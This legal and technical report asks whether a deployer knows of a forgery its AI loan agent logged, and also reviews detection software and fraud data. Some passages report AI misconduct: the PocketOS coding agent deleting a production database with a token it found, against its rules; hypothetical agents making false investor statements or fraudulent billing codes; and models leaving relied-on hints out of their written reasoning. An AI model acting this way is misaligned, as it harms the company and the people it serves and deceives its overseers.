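In criminal cases, English courts traditionally looked for the company's "directing mind", usually its directors and the few people they had given real control. In *Tesco v Nattrass* (1972), a supermarket advertised cheap washing powder and then charged a shopper the full price, because an assistant had put out the wrong packets and the branch manager had not checked. The House of Lords held that the manager of one branch among hundreds was not part of Tesco's directing mind, so the company was not guilty.

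Parliament has since widened the rule for fraud and other economic crimes. Under section 196 of the Economic Crime and Corporate Transparency Act 2023, an organisation is guilty if a senior manager commits the offence while acting within their authority. The loan company's head of operations would probably count as a senior manager, but an employee who reviews files on the night shift would not.

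Outside criminal law, the best English authority for the lender may be *Meridian Global Funds* (1995), a Privy Council case from New Zealand. An investment manager used his company's authority to buy a large stake in another firm without telling the board. A statute required the company to disclose the stake as soon as it knew it had one. Lord Hoffmann held that the manager's knowledge was enough, because otherwise a board could put off disclosure by monitoring its investment managers as little as possible. A deployer that sends thousands of files through unsupervised software has a similar incentive. But Lord Hoffmann was deciding which person's knowledge counted as the company's, and he did not have to consider whether a company can know something that no person knows.

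American courts attribute an employee's knowledge to the company more readily. Since *New York Central Railroad v. United States* (1909), a company can be guilty of a crime that an employee, however junior, commits within the scope of the job and at least partly for the company's benefit. If the night-shift reviewer read the font warning, understood it and let the application through, an American prosecutor could try to convict the company based on what the reviewer knew and did.

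In *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987), the courts went further and combined what different employees knew. Banks had to report cash withdrawals above $10,000. On 31 occasions a customer withdrew more than that by handing one teller several cheques, each for less than $10,000. The bank filed no reports. The trial judge told the jurors that if one employee knew one part of the reporting requirement and another employee knew another part, the bank knew both. The appeals court approved this instruction, reasoning that companies divide work into small pieces and should not escape liability by doing so.

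This doctrine of collective knowledge would matter if one employee at the loan company knew that the borrower's file had a font warning and another knew that most font warnings turn out to be forgeries. It doesn't help with the unread log, because it combines what several people know, and nobody knew anything about this statement. Courts are also wary of extending it. In 2010 the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., refused to use it to prove knowledge under the False Claims Act, because a company could then be liable even if no employee had a culpable state of mind. English judges are warier still, and in *Armstrong v Strain* they rejected a similar combination in a claim for deceit.

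### What a human agent knows

Agency law also has a rule called *imputation*, under which a principal is treated as knowing what an agent knows, or has reason to know, if the fact matters to the agent's duties (Restatement (Third) of Agency, section 5.03). The brokerage would therefore be treated as knowing what the clerk noticed about the font, even if the clerk never mentioned it. There are exceptions, for instance where the agent is working against the principal. English law has a similar but narrower rule, which often depends on whether the agent had a duty to pass the information on.

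The loan agent's principal is the borrower, and there is no point in imputing knowledge of the forgery to her. To impute it to the deployer, the lender has to argue that the agent was also working for the deployer, as a brokerage's clerk works for the brokerage while serving its clients. That seems a fair description of a program that the deployer runs on its own servers for a fee.

The larger obstacle is that the rule applies to people. A comment in the Restatement says that a computer program cannot be an agent at common law, and that programs are "instrumentalities of the persons who use them". The Restatement dates from 2006, and a court could decide that the comment was meant for simpler programs. But the law imputes knowledge partly because a human agent has a duty to tell the principal what the principal needs to know. Software has no duties, and a warning it logs reaches a manager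 only if somebody has set the software up to send it.

Another reason for imputation applies much better to AI agents. If principals were not charged with their agents' knowledge, they could avoid inconvenient facts by acting through agents and telling them not to report back. A deployer can do this more thoroughly with software than with clerks, who may talk to others, resign or give evidence.

It is also unclear what the agent "noticed". A clerk who spots a strange font normally forms some belief about it. The agent might have written that the fonts differ, then that this is common in scanned documents, and then filed the statement. Or it might have given the page a suspicion score of 0.62. An agent also records far more than a clerk does, so a company with one alarming line among millions is in a different position from one whose clerk was alarmed. If every line counted as company knowledge,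 the deployer would know of every untidy scan, odd payment and spelling mistake in 10,000 files a month.

### Approaches that look for a person

*AI and the Law* (2025), a discussion paper from the Law Commission, which recommends law reform in England and Wales, starts from existing law. When an offence or civil claim requires knowledge, the relevant person must have had that knowledge, regardless of what information the AI system held.

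The paper's example is a company that lets an AI system handle all its communications with investors. The system learns that investors are more likely to sign if it makes false statements about the company's products, and nobody checks the messages before they go out. It is an offence under section 89 of the Financial Services Act 2012 to make a false statement knowingly or recklessly in order to induce someone to enter an investment agreement. The Commission thinks knowledge would be hard to prove because the company knew the system was sending messages but did not know of any particular one. Recklessness might also be hard to prove if the company had tested the system carefully and had not foreseen the false statements.

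The loan company could hardly claim to be unaware of the general risk of forgery, but that helps the lender only where recklessness is enough for liability. The two companies are in much the same position on knowledge, except that the loan company's system left a written warning. The Commission makes no proposals. It adds that a gap in liability may turn out to be acceptable, since plenty of harm already happens without anyone being liable.

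The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce reaches a similar result for civil claims. It rejects vicarious liability because software has no legal personality, and that reason also seems to rule out treating the software's knowledge as the deployer's. On its account of deceit, the font warning is relevant only if it reached a person who intended the falsehood or was reckless about it.

A defender of the lender might reply that legal personality has not always been necessary. Mukherjee and Chang (2026) point out in *Operational Agency* that enslaved people had no legal personhood under Roman law, yet masters were liable for the commercial dealings of the people they enslaved. A master was fully liable for transactions he had ordered, and otherwise liable only up to the value of the fund he had given the enslaved person to manage. The example shows that a legal system can make one person answer for the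 dealings of somebody it refuses to recognise as a person, but not that an English court would do so without legislation. The Roman rule also concerned liability for debts rather than knowledge.

The leading case on what an automated system's owner knew comes from Singapore. In April 2017 a fault cut the cryptocurrency exchange Quoine off from outside prices. The trading firm B2C2 had programmed its software to ask for ten bitcoin per ether, about 250 times the going rate, if it lacked market data. Quoine's platform was automatically closing some other customers' positions and accepted B2C2's prices on their behalf. Quoine reversed the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued. Quoine argued that the contracts were void because B2C2 had known that the other side was making a mistake.

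In *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), nobody at B2C2 knew of the trades as they happened. Most of the Court of Appeal judges held that the relevant knowledge was the programmer's, from when he wrote the software until the trades took place. He had not set the price to exploit other people's mistakes, so B2C2 won. Lord Mance dissented and would have asked what an honest and reasonable trader would have realised on learning what had happened.

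Under the majority's approach, a court considering the loan company's case would look at whoever decided what the agent does after it finds a mismatch. Suppose an engineer instructed the agent to record formatting problems but never to hold up an application because of them. The engineer then knew in advance that the agent would file statements with mismatched fonts. If the engineer also knew that three-quarters of those statements were forged, that would be close to knowing about each forgery, although a court following the *eBay* decision might still require knowledge of a particular file. If nobody wrote such an instruction and the decision to file came from the model, there may be no human decision to examine. The judges in *Quoine* stressed that both programs were deterministic, meaning that they always did the same thing in the same conditions, whereas a loan agent built on a language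 model may hold one statement and file an identical one the next day.

Lord Mance's approach suits the lender better, because an honest loan officer who read the warning would have telephoned the bank. But his test concerned mistake in contract law, and it comes close to a standard of what the company ought to have known.

Peterson and Nolette, in an article on Mondaq, describe the resulting gap in American criminal law. In one of their examples, a struggling hospital tells an AI agent to maximise its receipts without breaking the law. After some months, the agent starts assigning false billing codes that inflate what the government pays. A person who knowingly did this would be guilty of healthcare fraud, but nobody did. The hospital is also hard to convict because, in the words of a 2009 appeal decision they quote, a company's criminal liability "depends on the wrongful intent of specific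 employees".

They expect prosecutors to turn to civil statutes, many of which do not require knowledge, and suggest that legislatures could lower the mental element of some crimes to negligence. In the loan example, the gap concerns only the deployer's part in the borrower's fraud. That part becomes harder to prosecute as the company employs fewer people to read its files. If a second AI agent reads and closes the first one's warnings, it may be that nobody at the company ever knew about the fraud.

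### Approaches that count the system

Mukherjee and Chang want courts to use an AI system's behaviour as evidence about the people behind it. How the system pursues goals would stand in for intent, how it makes predictions would stand in for foresight, and its safety design would stand in for the standard of care. A court would then map how developers, deployers, users and software influenced one another, and divide responsibility among the people and companies without making the software a legal person.

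On this approach, a font warning is evidence that the deployer could have foreseen the forgery from its own system's output, and the lack of any response to the warning is evidence about the system's design. The developer might share responsibility if its model regularly logged warnings and then proceeded anyway. This is a sensible way to use the log in a negligence claim, but it is less convincing where a statute requires knowledge. A company does not foresee a forgery merely because its system produced a warning, and treating the warning as a substitute for foresight assumes what the lender has to prove.

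In *The Extended Corporate Mind* (2020), Mihailis Diamantis makes a bolder proposal, arguing that the law must sometimes treat a company as knowing what is on its servers and intending what its automated systems decide. He worries that companies will otherwise become steadily harder to hold liable as they move decisions from employees to algorithms. He draws on the "extended mind" thesis of the philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers. They imagined Otto, a man with Alzheimer's disease who writes down addresses in a notebook and looks them up as other people would recall them, and argued that the notebook is part of his memory, so he knows a museum's address before he looks it up.

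A loan company that hands every application to an agent relies on it at least as heavily as Otto relies on his notebook, so there is a good case that the company knows the balance the agent copied into the form. The case is weaker for the font warning. Otto constantly consults his notebook and trusts what he finds there, but nobody at the loan company consulted the log, and the agent did not act on the warning. A supporter of Diamantis could answer that a person who notices something odd and ignores it has still noticed it. Much would depend on whether the warning was part of the agent's working process or only a record it left.

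Legislators can also settle the question by statute, as Parliament did for insurance. Businesses that buy insurance must disclose what matters to the risk, except for things the insurer knows or ought to know. Under section 5 of the Insurance Act 2015, an insurer ought to know information that it holds and that is readily available to the people deciding whether to insure. A similar rule for loan agents would cover a font warning displayed beside the application, but perhaps not one recorded only in a technical log. The rule would establish only constructive knowledge, meaning what the deployer ought to have known, so it would not satisfy a criminal statute that requires actual knowledge.

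### The credit union that did not read its warnings

In 2025 an American appeals court decided *Studco Building Systems US, LLC v. 1st Advantage Federal Credit Union*, a case very like the opening example except that it concerned a bank transfer. Judge Niemeyer (2025) explains that Studco, a metal fabricator in New York State, had bought steel from Olympic Steel for more than nine years. In October 2018 hackers got into Studco's email and, posing as Olympic, told Studco to send payments to a new account at 1st Advantage, a local credit union in Virginia.

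Studco didn't check, despite several clues. The emails came from "Olysteel.net", but Olympic used "Olysteel.com". The message was badly written, and an Ohio steel company had no obvious reason to bank with a credit union in Newport News. Studco made four payments, $558,868.71 in all, naming "Olympic Steel Inc" as the payee and using the account number it had received. The account belonged to Lesa Taylor, a longtime customer of the credit union. She passed the money on, believing this was part of a job assisting estate agents, and nobody recovered any of it.

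The credit union's software compared the name on each incoming payment with the name on the account. It recorded four warnings for Studco's payments, which read "Tape name does not contain file last name TAYLOR". The software produced hundreds or thousands of such warnings a day, many for differences as small as a missing initial. It did not notify anyone, and staff did not routinely review the reports. No one read the four warnings until after Studco's president reported the fraud.

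Studco sued under section 4A-207 of the Uniform Commercial Code, a model law adopted by the American states. The section lets the receiving bank rely on the number when the name and number on a payment refer to different people, as long as the bank "does not know" of the mismatch. The Code defines knowledge as actual knowledge. The trial judge nevertheless ruled for Studco and awarded it the full amount. He relied on another provision of the Code, under which an organisation's knowledge takes effect from the time due diligence would have brought it to the attention of the person handling the transaction. He thought that if the credit union had used reasonable routines, the warnings would have alerted it at the first payment.

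The Fourth Circuit reversed the trial judge's decision in March 2025. Niemeyer held that the due diligence provision only fixes when knowledge takes effect and does not change what knowledge is. Nobody at the credit union had actually known of the mismatch, so it was not liable. Section 4A-207 states that the bank "need not determine" whether the name and number match, and it would be strange to impose liability for failing to read a comparison that the bank had no duty to make. The trial judge's reading still had some basis, since the provision mentions knowledge and seems to be about organisations that fail to pass information along. Katten's *The More You Know Can Hurt You* records that the court amended its opinion in early April.

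Judge Wynn agreed that Studco should lose but, unlike the majority, thought there was evidence of knowledge. At most two of the payments had arrived, without prompting any reaction, when Taylor's attempts to wire money overseas set off a sanctions alert on 25 October. The compliance manager opened an investigation and looked at the account's history, but he kept no record of what he had reviewed and gave inconsistent evidence about it. Two more payments, worth over $150,000, arrived in November. Wynn thought a court could infer that someone had seen the earlier warnings by then. He still ruled against Studco because he thought the Code let it seek a refund only from its own bank.

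*Studco* supports the deployer on the narrow point that an unread automated warning does not amount to actual knowledge. Its other reasons are harder to transfer. The rule on account numbers exists so that banks can process payments without anybody reading them, and Niemeyer feared gridlock if they had to investigate every missing initial. No statute tells the deployer of a loan agent that it need not examine a bank statement, and reading documents is what the agent is for. (Britain and the EU now require many banks to check payees' names, so even for payments the American rule is not the only workable one.)

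The official comment to the Code also says that it is fair to leave the loss with the person who dealt with the impostor and supplied the wrong number, which was Studco. In the loan example, the deployer dealt with the forger and supplied the forged statement to the lender, so the lender could argue by the same reasoning that the deployer should bear the loss.

### "The man who wielded the hammer"

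At a Reuters event in Austin on 25 September 2026, FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson promised to resist "anthropomorphizing" AI agents for as long as he holds the post (Bolt, 2026, *The FTC Chairman Issues a Warning to AI Companies About ‘Rogue’ AI*). He doesn't accept that they break loose or have desires of their own. He said that in many incidents where companies had claimed this, the audit trails showed that the agents had been told to do what they did. He said "the man who wielded the hammer" should suffer the consequences.

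Brinsa (2026) points out in *Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi* that these remarks are not law and that some incidents are less clear-cut. In April 2026, a coding agent at PocketOS, which makes software for car rental firms, deleted the company's production database in about nine seconds. The agent broke its written safety rules, but it used an access token it had found in the company's own files.

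Treating the agent as a tool may help the deployer as much as the lender. A tool cannot know anything, so on Ferguson's view the font warning cannot be the agent's knowledge and there is nothing to impute. The people who used the tool are the borrower, who told it to apply, and whoever at the deployer set it up to file flagged statements. Ferguson's description of the wrongdoer gives no way to choose between them.

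Ferguson's 2024 dissent in the Rytr case is a better indication. As Brinsa recalls, he was already using the "has reason to know" standard that the FTC now uses for AI tools. A deployer whose log is full of accurate warnings about one borrower arguably has reason to know, even if nobody has read the log. Under that standard, *Studco* might have been decided differently.

Criminal statutes may be harder to apply to AI agents. Zweifel-Keegan reports in *The FTC says your company's agents are your problem* that the law professor Paul Ohm told a Senate subcommittee that hacking laws are poorly suited to AI agents because they require a person to act intentionally.

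### The opening case under each approach

The table assumes that the agent recorded the mismatched font before it filed the statement and that no employee read the log.

| Approach | Did the deployer know? | What could change the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Law Commission's account of English law | No | A senior manager read the warning |
| Taskforce's account of deceit | No | Someone responsible for the agent was reckless about what it sent |
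| American employer liability | No | Any employee read the warning and let the filing go ahead |
| *Quoine* | Only if the programmer did | An instruction to file flagged statements |
| *Studco* | No | Evidence that somebody opened the report in time |
| Mukherjee and Chang | Not as such, but the warning is evidence of foresight | How the system was meant to handle doubts |
| Diamantis | Possibly | How far the company relied on the agent's judgment |
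| Ferguson's remarks | The agent knew nothing | A "reason to know" standard |

Under current law, the deployer probably did not know of the forgery, at least if its managers had no suspicion that would trigger the test for wilful blindness. The lender would therefore do better to sue in negligence, where it can use the agent's warning without proving that anyone read it. It would still have to show that the deployer owed it a duty of care, but the warning is very strong evidence that the forgery was detectable, since the deployer's own system detected it.

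### What the log could prove

The most useful entry may come from the document system rather than the agent. Most such systems record who opened a file and when, which could show that a reviewer looked at the borrower's application between the warning and the filing. In *Studco*, the compliance manager had kept no notes, so the argument over what he knew depended on his memory. A time-stamped access record would have settled much of that argument, for one side or the other.

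The agent's instructions are nearly as important. Zweifel-Keegan thinks Ferguson's emphasis on audit trails means that companies will need logs they cannot alter, showing who authorised a task, what the agent was permitted to do and what limits applied. For the loan agent, these logs should include earlier versions of its settings. If an entry showed that a manager raised the threshold for holding a suspicious statement a week after complaints about slow approvals, it would be better evidence of that manager's state of mind than any number of font warnings.

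The agent's own account of its reasoning needs more caution. *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Anthropic, 2025) found that when models used hints planted in test questions, they often didn't mention them in their written reasoning. Those models are now old, but the finding is a reason not to treat a log as a record of what led the agent to file. The PocketOS agent wrote a confession after deleting the database, listing the principles it had violated, but an explanation written afterwards cannot show what the agent had noticed beforehand. A font warning time-stamped before the filing is much better evidence, though it shows only that the system produced those words at that moment.

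Missing records can also help prove knowledge, but the lender has to show that they existed. Studco claimed that the credit union had destroyed alerts from a separate fraud-monitoring system, which staff did review daily, and asked the court to infer that the alerts would have proved knowledge. The claim failed because undisputed evidence showed that this system had never produced an alert about Taylor's account.

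## What checks on documents can detect, and at what cost

The font warning in the loan agent's log was useful because the borrower had changed the digits. But many forgeries have matching fonts, and some genuine statements mix fonts. What a deployer could have learned depends on the kind of check it ran and how often that check is wrong.

A check can also correctly confirm that nobody has altered a file since the bank issued it, but this does not prove that its contents are true, and even true contents can mislead. The applicant in an earlier example who borrowed $30,000 from her brother for a day had an unaltered statement with a correct balance, so no inspection of it would find anything wrong. A lender would learn more by asking for three months of statements or asking where the money came from.

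### How the checks work

The most direct check is to inspect the file itself. Besides the visible page, a PDF contains its fonts, the name of the software that produced it, dates, and sometimes earlier revisions. *TrustPaper for forged PDF with Issuer Fingerprints* (2026) describes a method that compares these features with the issuer's usual output. The comparison must be specific to each issuer because an oddity in one organisation's files may be routine in another's. For example, signing a PDF legitimately adds a revision, so a check that treated every revision as tampering would flag properly signed files. For scanned pages, *Scanned documents forensics* (Gardella, 2025) describes a search for colour traces that scanning leaves on genuine characters but not on inserted ones.

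Inspection works badly when the upload has lost these traces. A phone photo of a printed statement has none of the original file's structure, and many honest people upload phone photos. A document that was false from the start, such as a payslip from a sham employer, also has no such traces to find.

An agent can also compare facts across the documents. Account numbers should match, the running balance should add up, and the salary on a payslip should appear as a deposit. A loan agent reads all of this anyway, so the comparison adds little work. *Generation of Programmatic Rules for Document Forgery Detection Using Large Language Models* (2025) uses AI models to write such checks as code. A forger can defeat the comparison by changing every document consistently.

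The deployer can get the record from its issuer instead of relying on the borrower's copy. With her permission, it could read the balance through a data connection to her bank, and an American lender can obtain tax records from the Internal Revenue Service. Editing a PDF would not change what the deployer sees in those records. But she might connect someone else's account or leave out the one with the overdraft, and the bank's records would show her brother's $30,000 just as they would show her own money.

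There may be no database for checking an employer's letter, so the deployer has to contact the supposed author. It needs to find the phone number independently, since a forger can print an accomplice's number on the letter. In *Studco*, a call to Olympic Steel's usual number would probably have exposed the fraud before the first payment. A call proves little if the person who answers is careless or involved in the fraud.

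A digital signature gives stronger proof of origin. The bank uses a secret key to compute a code from the exact contents of the statement, and anyone with the matching public key can verify it. Changing one digit makes the verification fail. A valid signature shows that whoever holds the secret key signed those contents, so the deployer must also confirm that the key belongs to the bank. A forger can most easily avoid this check by submitting an unsigned copy, which works as long as many genuine statements are unsigned.

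Verifiable credentials apply the same idea to individual facts. A bank would issue the borrower a signed digital statement of her balance, which she would keep in an app and present to lenders. Some designs would let her prove that the balance exceeds $50,000 without revealing the exact amount or any transactions. The credential would still prove only what the bank had recorded at the time of issue.

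Some AI companies instead label what their models produce. The Decoder's *ChatGPT’s new image model makes document forgery much easier* explains that images from OpenAI's GPT-4o carry metadata marking them as AI-generated, but that reading it requires a special tool and users may be able to remove it. The label is therefore good evidence that a document is fake, but a missing label is very little evidence that it is genuine.

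Finally, a person reviewing the file can notice that a story makes no sense even when all the numbers agree, but this takes time, as *Expenses fraud*, from the British accountants' body ICAEW, points out.

### Ten thousand applications

An earlier example assumed that 2 per cent of statements were forged and that a $2 check caught most of them. Suppose instead, again with illustrative figures, that forgery is rarer and the check is worse and more expensive. Of 10,000 applications, 50 contain a forged statement. A check costing $20 a file catches 30 of them and wrongly flags 199 (2 per cent) of the 9,950 honest applications. The deployer then has 229 flagged files, 13 per cent of which contain a forged statement.

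That percentage is the check's *precision*. If *p* is the share of all files that are forged, *d* the share of forgeries the check catches, and *a* the share of honest files it wrongly flags, then

precision = *pd* / (*pd* + (1 − *p*)*a*).

With *p* = 0.005, *d* = 0.6 and *a* = 0.02, the precision is 13 per cent. If 200 of the applications were forged instead of 50, the same check would have a precision of 38 per cent. To judge how seriously to take an alert, a manager therefore needs to know how common forgery is among the applications, as well as the check's error rates. At 13 per cent, a flagged file is 26 times as likely to be forged as a file picked at random, which is a good reason to ask questions, but most of the people flagged are honest.

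Asking the issuing bank about each flagged file, at $15 a file, costs $3,435. If the banks answer correctly, this clears the 199 honest applicants and confirms the 30 forgeries. The other 20 forgeries go undetected. Screening every file in the first step costs $200,000, so the two steps together cost about $6,800 for each forgery caught. If one forgery in ten would have cost a lender $40,000, as in the earlier example, the two steps prevent about $120,000 of losses for about $203,000.

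On these figures, the deployer would do better to skip the screening and ask the banks about every file, which would cost $150,000 and might catch all 50 forgeries. Real prices could easily reverse the result, and some banks would answer slowly or not at all. Still, a deployer should not assume that inspecting files is cheaper than confirming them with the banks.

### Tests of detection software

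Zhang, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *GPT4o-Receipt*, asked five AI models whether each of 1,235 receipt images was AI-generated. Of these, 935 were AI-generated and 300 were real. Thirty people rated how realistic the same images looked, and the researchers counted a score of three or less out of five as a detection. The last column of the table applies each pair of error rates to the loan example.

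| Detector | AI-made receipts caught | Real receipts wrongly flagged | Precision with 50 forgeries in 10,000 files |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 97.2% | 7.0% | 6.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 80.7% | 2.3% | 15.0% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 53.0% | 5.7% | 4.5% |
| Grok 4 | 99.9% | 90.3% | 0.6% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 11.4% | 1.7% | 3.3% |
| People | 77.0% | 12.0% | 3.1% |

Claude Sonnet 4 did best in the test, and about 98 per cent of the receipts it flagged were AI-made, but three-quarters of all the receipts tested were fakes. Among 10,000 loan applications with 50 forgeries, the same error rates would produce about 700 false alarms. Gemini 2.5 Flash missed more fakes in the test, but its alerts on the loan applications would be right more than twice as often.

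The main giveaway was that prices often didn't add up to the subtotal, because the image generator drew plausible numbers without calculating them. Zhang and colleagues expect these errors to become rarer as generators improve. A borrower who edited a real statement could also avoid them by correcting the running balance.

*AIForge-Doc* (Wu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tests detectors on small edits, which are closer to the loan example. The researchers used AI tools to change one number or number-bearing phrase in each of 4,061 receipts and forms, at about a cent per edit. They measured detectors by AUC, the chance that a detector gives a forged image a higher suspicion score than a genuine one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. TruFor, a general tool for finding altered images, scored 0.751, against 0.96 on an older collection. DocTamper's detector, designed for documents, scored 0.563,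 and GPT-4o scored 0.509. None of the three had been trained on forgeries of this kind, and tools trained on them might do better.

*Beyond Natural Images* (Fu, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tested six detectors on AI-generated versions of 545 photographed documents, with false alarms held at 5 per cent. Average detection rates ranged from about 5 to 59 per cent. When ordinary photos were used to make AI-generated versions in the same way, the best detector caught 73 per cent of them. Training on documents closed part of the gap.

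ChannelNews' *AI Can Fake Receipts In Seconds But Can’t Detect Them, Researchers Warn* reports a test of more than 3,000 documents that researchers altered with OpenAI's GPT-Image-2. AI models could not reliably spot the fakes. People were right 50.1 per cent of the time, about the same as chance.

Newer models have replaced most of the general-purpose models in these tests. A current model might catch more forgeries, but forgers can use the newer models too.

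An AI model's explanation for an alert also needs checking. According to *DocShield* (2026), models often produce plausible but fabricated reasons when the traces of tampering are subtle. If the loan agent's log lists mismatched fonts as the reason for an alert, a reviewer should first check whether the fonts differ.

### Tests on identity documents

The US Department of Homeland Security tested seven commercial products for checking identity documents between July 2025 and January 2026. *Separating Signal from Noise*, by Microblink, one of the companies that took part, says the test used more than 2,000 IDs from 24 states. Five products accepted too many fakes to meet the department's minimum standard and four rejected too many genuine documents, according to Biometric Update's *DHS RIVR results suggest most ID document validation disastrously ineffective*. One product rejected over 97 per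 cent of genuine IDs and still accepted more than 10 per cent of the fakes.

The two strongest products made different trade-offs. Biometric Update's *Identy biometric PAD, Incode and Microblink document validation among RIVR winners* reports that Microblink accepted 0.88 per cent of fakes and rejected 3.15 per cent of genuine IDs, while Incode accepted 13.79 per cent of fakes but rejected only 0.6 per cent of genuine IDs. So a court or deployer can't work out how many forgeries will get through just from the fact that a product is well known.

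Academic tests have also found high error rates. In *FantasyID*, Korshunov, Mohammadi and colleagues (2025) set leading detectors to a 10 per cent false-alarm rate, and the detectors still missed close to half of the digitally manipulated ID cards. The test used invented cards because privacy law keeps most real ones out of research. The survey *From Forgeries to Foundation Models* (2026) found no public collection that covers physical fakes, digital edits and fully AI-generated IDs together, so a detector's results on any one collection are a weak guide to how well it would perform against real criminals.

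Fraunhofer AISEC's *Can Generative Models Actually Forge Realistic Identity Documents?* summarises a study in which image generators copied the general look of IDs but not their materials or security features. The study concludes that people overestimate the risk of perfect AI-made IDs, especially where checks examine material and texture. This offers little reassurance to a lender checking a bank statement, which has no hologram and usually arrives as a PDF.

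### What experienced reviewers noticed

Practitioners disagree about how convincing AI-made documents are. Experian's fraud chief, whose company sells fraud detection, says they are "near impossible" to detect (Tchetchenian, 2026). A contributor to ICAEW's article had yet to see a genuinely convincing AI-generated receipt.

The test closest to the loan example suggests that reviewers miss a lot. For *Can Loan Processors and Underwriters Spot AI-Edited Statements?*, Ren, Shen and colleagues (2026) took 47 genuine documents belonging to one person, including bank statements, payslips and tax forms. AI agents changed the names, addresses and identifying numbers to create files for three fictitious applicants. Three people with experience of underwriting or loan processing each reviewed one applicant's file, without knowing that it contained forgeries.

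Only 14 of their 132 judgements (10.6 per cent) raised a concern that matched a real edit. All 14 involved mismatched account or taxpayer numbers. Nobody identified an edit from its appearance, and some of the visual flaws they reported, such as odd shading, were also in the originals.

The editing left many mismatches. Reviewers mentioned one in 9 of the 23 documents that contradicted themselves, but in just 5 of the 78 that contradicted only another document in the file. They found nothing in the 31 documents with no mismatch. Software that compared every number might have caught the mismatches that reviewers missed in 87 documents, but it would also have flagged some honest people with several accounts.

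Three reviewers are too few to represent a profession. They each earned $25 or $30, and a lender with $40,000 at stake might check more carefully. Every document was a forgery, so the study can't show how often such reviewers would wrongly suspect honest applicants. The edits also changed none of the balances, whereas a borrower who inflates her balance may create sums that don't add up. Scam.ai, which employs some of the researchers, sells detection software and also has ties to the receipt study and *AIForge-Doc*.

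### Whether forged documents are becoming more common

No official statistics seem to count AI-made receipts, statements or identity papers separately. The available figures cover fraud in general or false documents made by any method, and they don't all show the same trend.

Companies in Britain report fraud to a national database run by the non-profit Cifas. Cifas' *Fraudscape 2026* (2026) counted more than 444,000 cases in 2025, a record and 6 per cent more than in 2024. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Fraud Cases Hit Record High in 2026* reports that identity fraud rose 9 per cent in the first half of 2026 compared with a year earlier, while reports of "false identity" fell 35 per cent. Cifas figures in Mortgage Soup's *Mortgage fraud rises across every category* show that false applications fell 26 per cent across all sectors, from 8,576 to 6,368, but increased for mortgages and rose by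 a third, to 895, in the wider loans sector.

The statistics include only cases that companies noticed and reported, so a fall could mean either that fewer people are forging documents or that the forgeries have improved.

Australian data have similar limits. *AUSTRAC uncovers coordinated mortgage fraud, FBAA calls for industry unity* (Martin, 2026) reports that the country's financial-crime regulator flagged hundreds of millions of dollars in suspected fraudulent home loans, but this figure is not a count of AI-made documents. *Nearly one in five Australians say they used AI on loan documents* (Martin, 2026) describes a survey of 1,018 respondents in which 18 per cent of borrowers said they had used AI on loan documents, most often bank statements, but a single survey cannot show a trend.

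Equifax, a credit bureau that sells detection tools, reports the steepest rise. Its *First Party Fraud Rises Amidst Economic Pressures* covers Canadians who commit fraud in their own names. In banking and deposits, falsified financial information made up 1.5 per cent of such cases at the end of 2024 and 21 per cent a year later. That share could have risen because Equifax got better at detecting falsified information or because other kinds of fraud fell. Over the same period, fraud rates for mortgage and car-loan applications went down.

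It is more certain that forging a convincing document has become cheap than that many more borrowers are doing it. Whether many more borrowers are doing it matters more to a deployer deciding whether to buy a check, and confirming a random sample of its own files with the issuing banks would answer that question better than any of these figures.

### Costs to honest applicants

In the illustrative example, 199 honest people wait while the deployer contacts their banks. If each wait lasts three days, a few of them may lose a house to another buyer. The deployer can reduce the harm by contacting the banks immediately and by describing the request as routine, which is true for most flagged files. Rejecting everyone flagged would be quicker, but it would turn away more than six honest applicants for every forger.

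Stronger checks can also be more intrusive. A bank connection may reveal months of purchases when the lender needs only a balance, and sending statements to an outside AI service creates another copy of them. *Generation of Programmatic Rules* uses models that run on local data for this reason. The least intrusive option would be a credential that proves only the fact the lender needs, but the borrower's bank would have to offer one.

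False alarms also affect some applicants more than others. As Ren and colleagues point out, legitimate applicants may have several accounts, a recent change of address, or banks that mask account numbers in different ways. A check trained on statements from large banks may flag a genuine one from a small credit union. In an earlier round of the Homeland Security tests, accuracy depended partly on the type of ID, the state that issued it and the phone used to photograph it, as Biometric Update's *Remote selfie verification challenges raise questions about US fraud reduction plans* reports.

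An average false-alarm rate can hide a much higher rate for people with unusual papers. Suppose 500 of the 9,950 honest applicants have unusual papers, and the check flags 100 of them and 99 of the other 9,450. The overall false-alarm rate is still 2 per cent, but it is 20 per cent for people with unusual papers and about 1 per cent for the rest. If other deployers use the same product, it will probably flag the same people wherever they apply.

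Confirmation from the issuer would clear many applicants whose documents are in doubt, but it is especially hard to get for some of those who most need it. A recent immigrant's savings may be in a foreign bank that doesn't answer lenders' questions, and a cleaner whose clients pay in cash may have no employer to phone. A deployer that accepts only records it can fetch automatically would stop many forgers, but it would also exclude these applicants without anyone examining their documents.

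## Whether these standards encourage or discourage checking

Contacting the issuing bank about a suspicious statement may be the careful thing to do, but whether it saves a deployer money depends on the liability rule. Under some rules, a deployer that checks documents saves far more in damages than it spends on checking, while under others it saves nothing and creates records that a lender's lawyers can use against it.

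### The deployer's bill

The same loan agent receives 10,000 applications, including 50 forged statements. A $20 check catches 30 of the forgeries and wrongly flags 199 honest applicants. In earlier calculations, we assumed that one forgery in ten would cost a lender $40,000. Here we assume that every forgery would, and that each false alarm costs the deployer $100 in compensation to the applicant for the delay. These figures are illustrative and leave out the calls to banks, which would add only $3,435.

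Without checks, lenders lose $2 million. Checking costs $219,900 ($200,000 for the screening and $19,900 for the delays) and prevents $1.2 million of losses, so somebody should do it, but the deployer may not gain by doing it. The table assumes that the deployer refuses to file the forgeries it catches, and that lenders discover every other forgery and sue.

| Rule | Bill without checks | Bill with checks | Effect of checking |
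|---|---|---|---|
| Actual knowledge | $0 | $219,900 | Costs $219,900 |
| Negligence | $1,200,000 | $219,900 | Saves $980,100 |
| Strict liability | $2,000,000 | $1,019,900 | Saves $980,100 |

Under an actual-knowledge rule, the deployer is better off not checking the documents. The same is true if only the borrower is liable, or if the deployer is liable only when it intended the fraud.

Under negligence, the deployer owes $1.2 million instead of $2 million because the check would have missed the other 20 forgeries, so omitting it did not cause those losses. This row also applies only if the deployer owes lenders a duty of care. If a court finds no duty, the deployer pays nothing and has no more reason to check than under an actual-knowledge rule.

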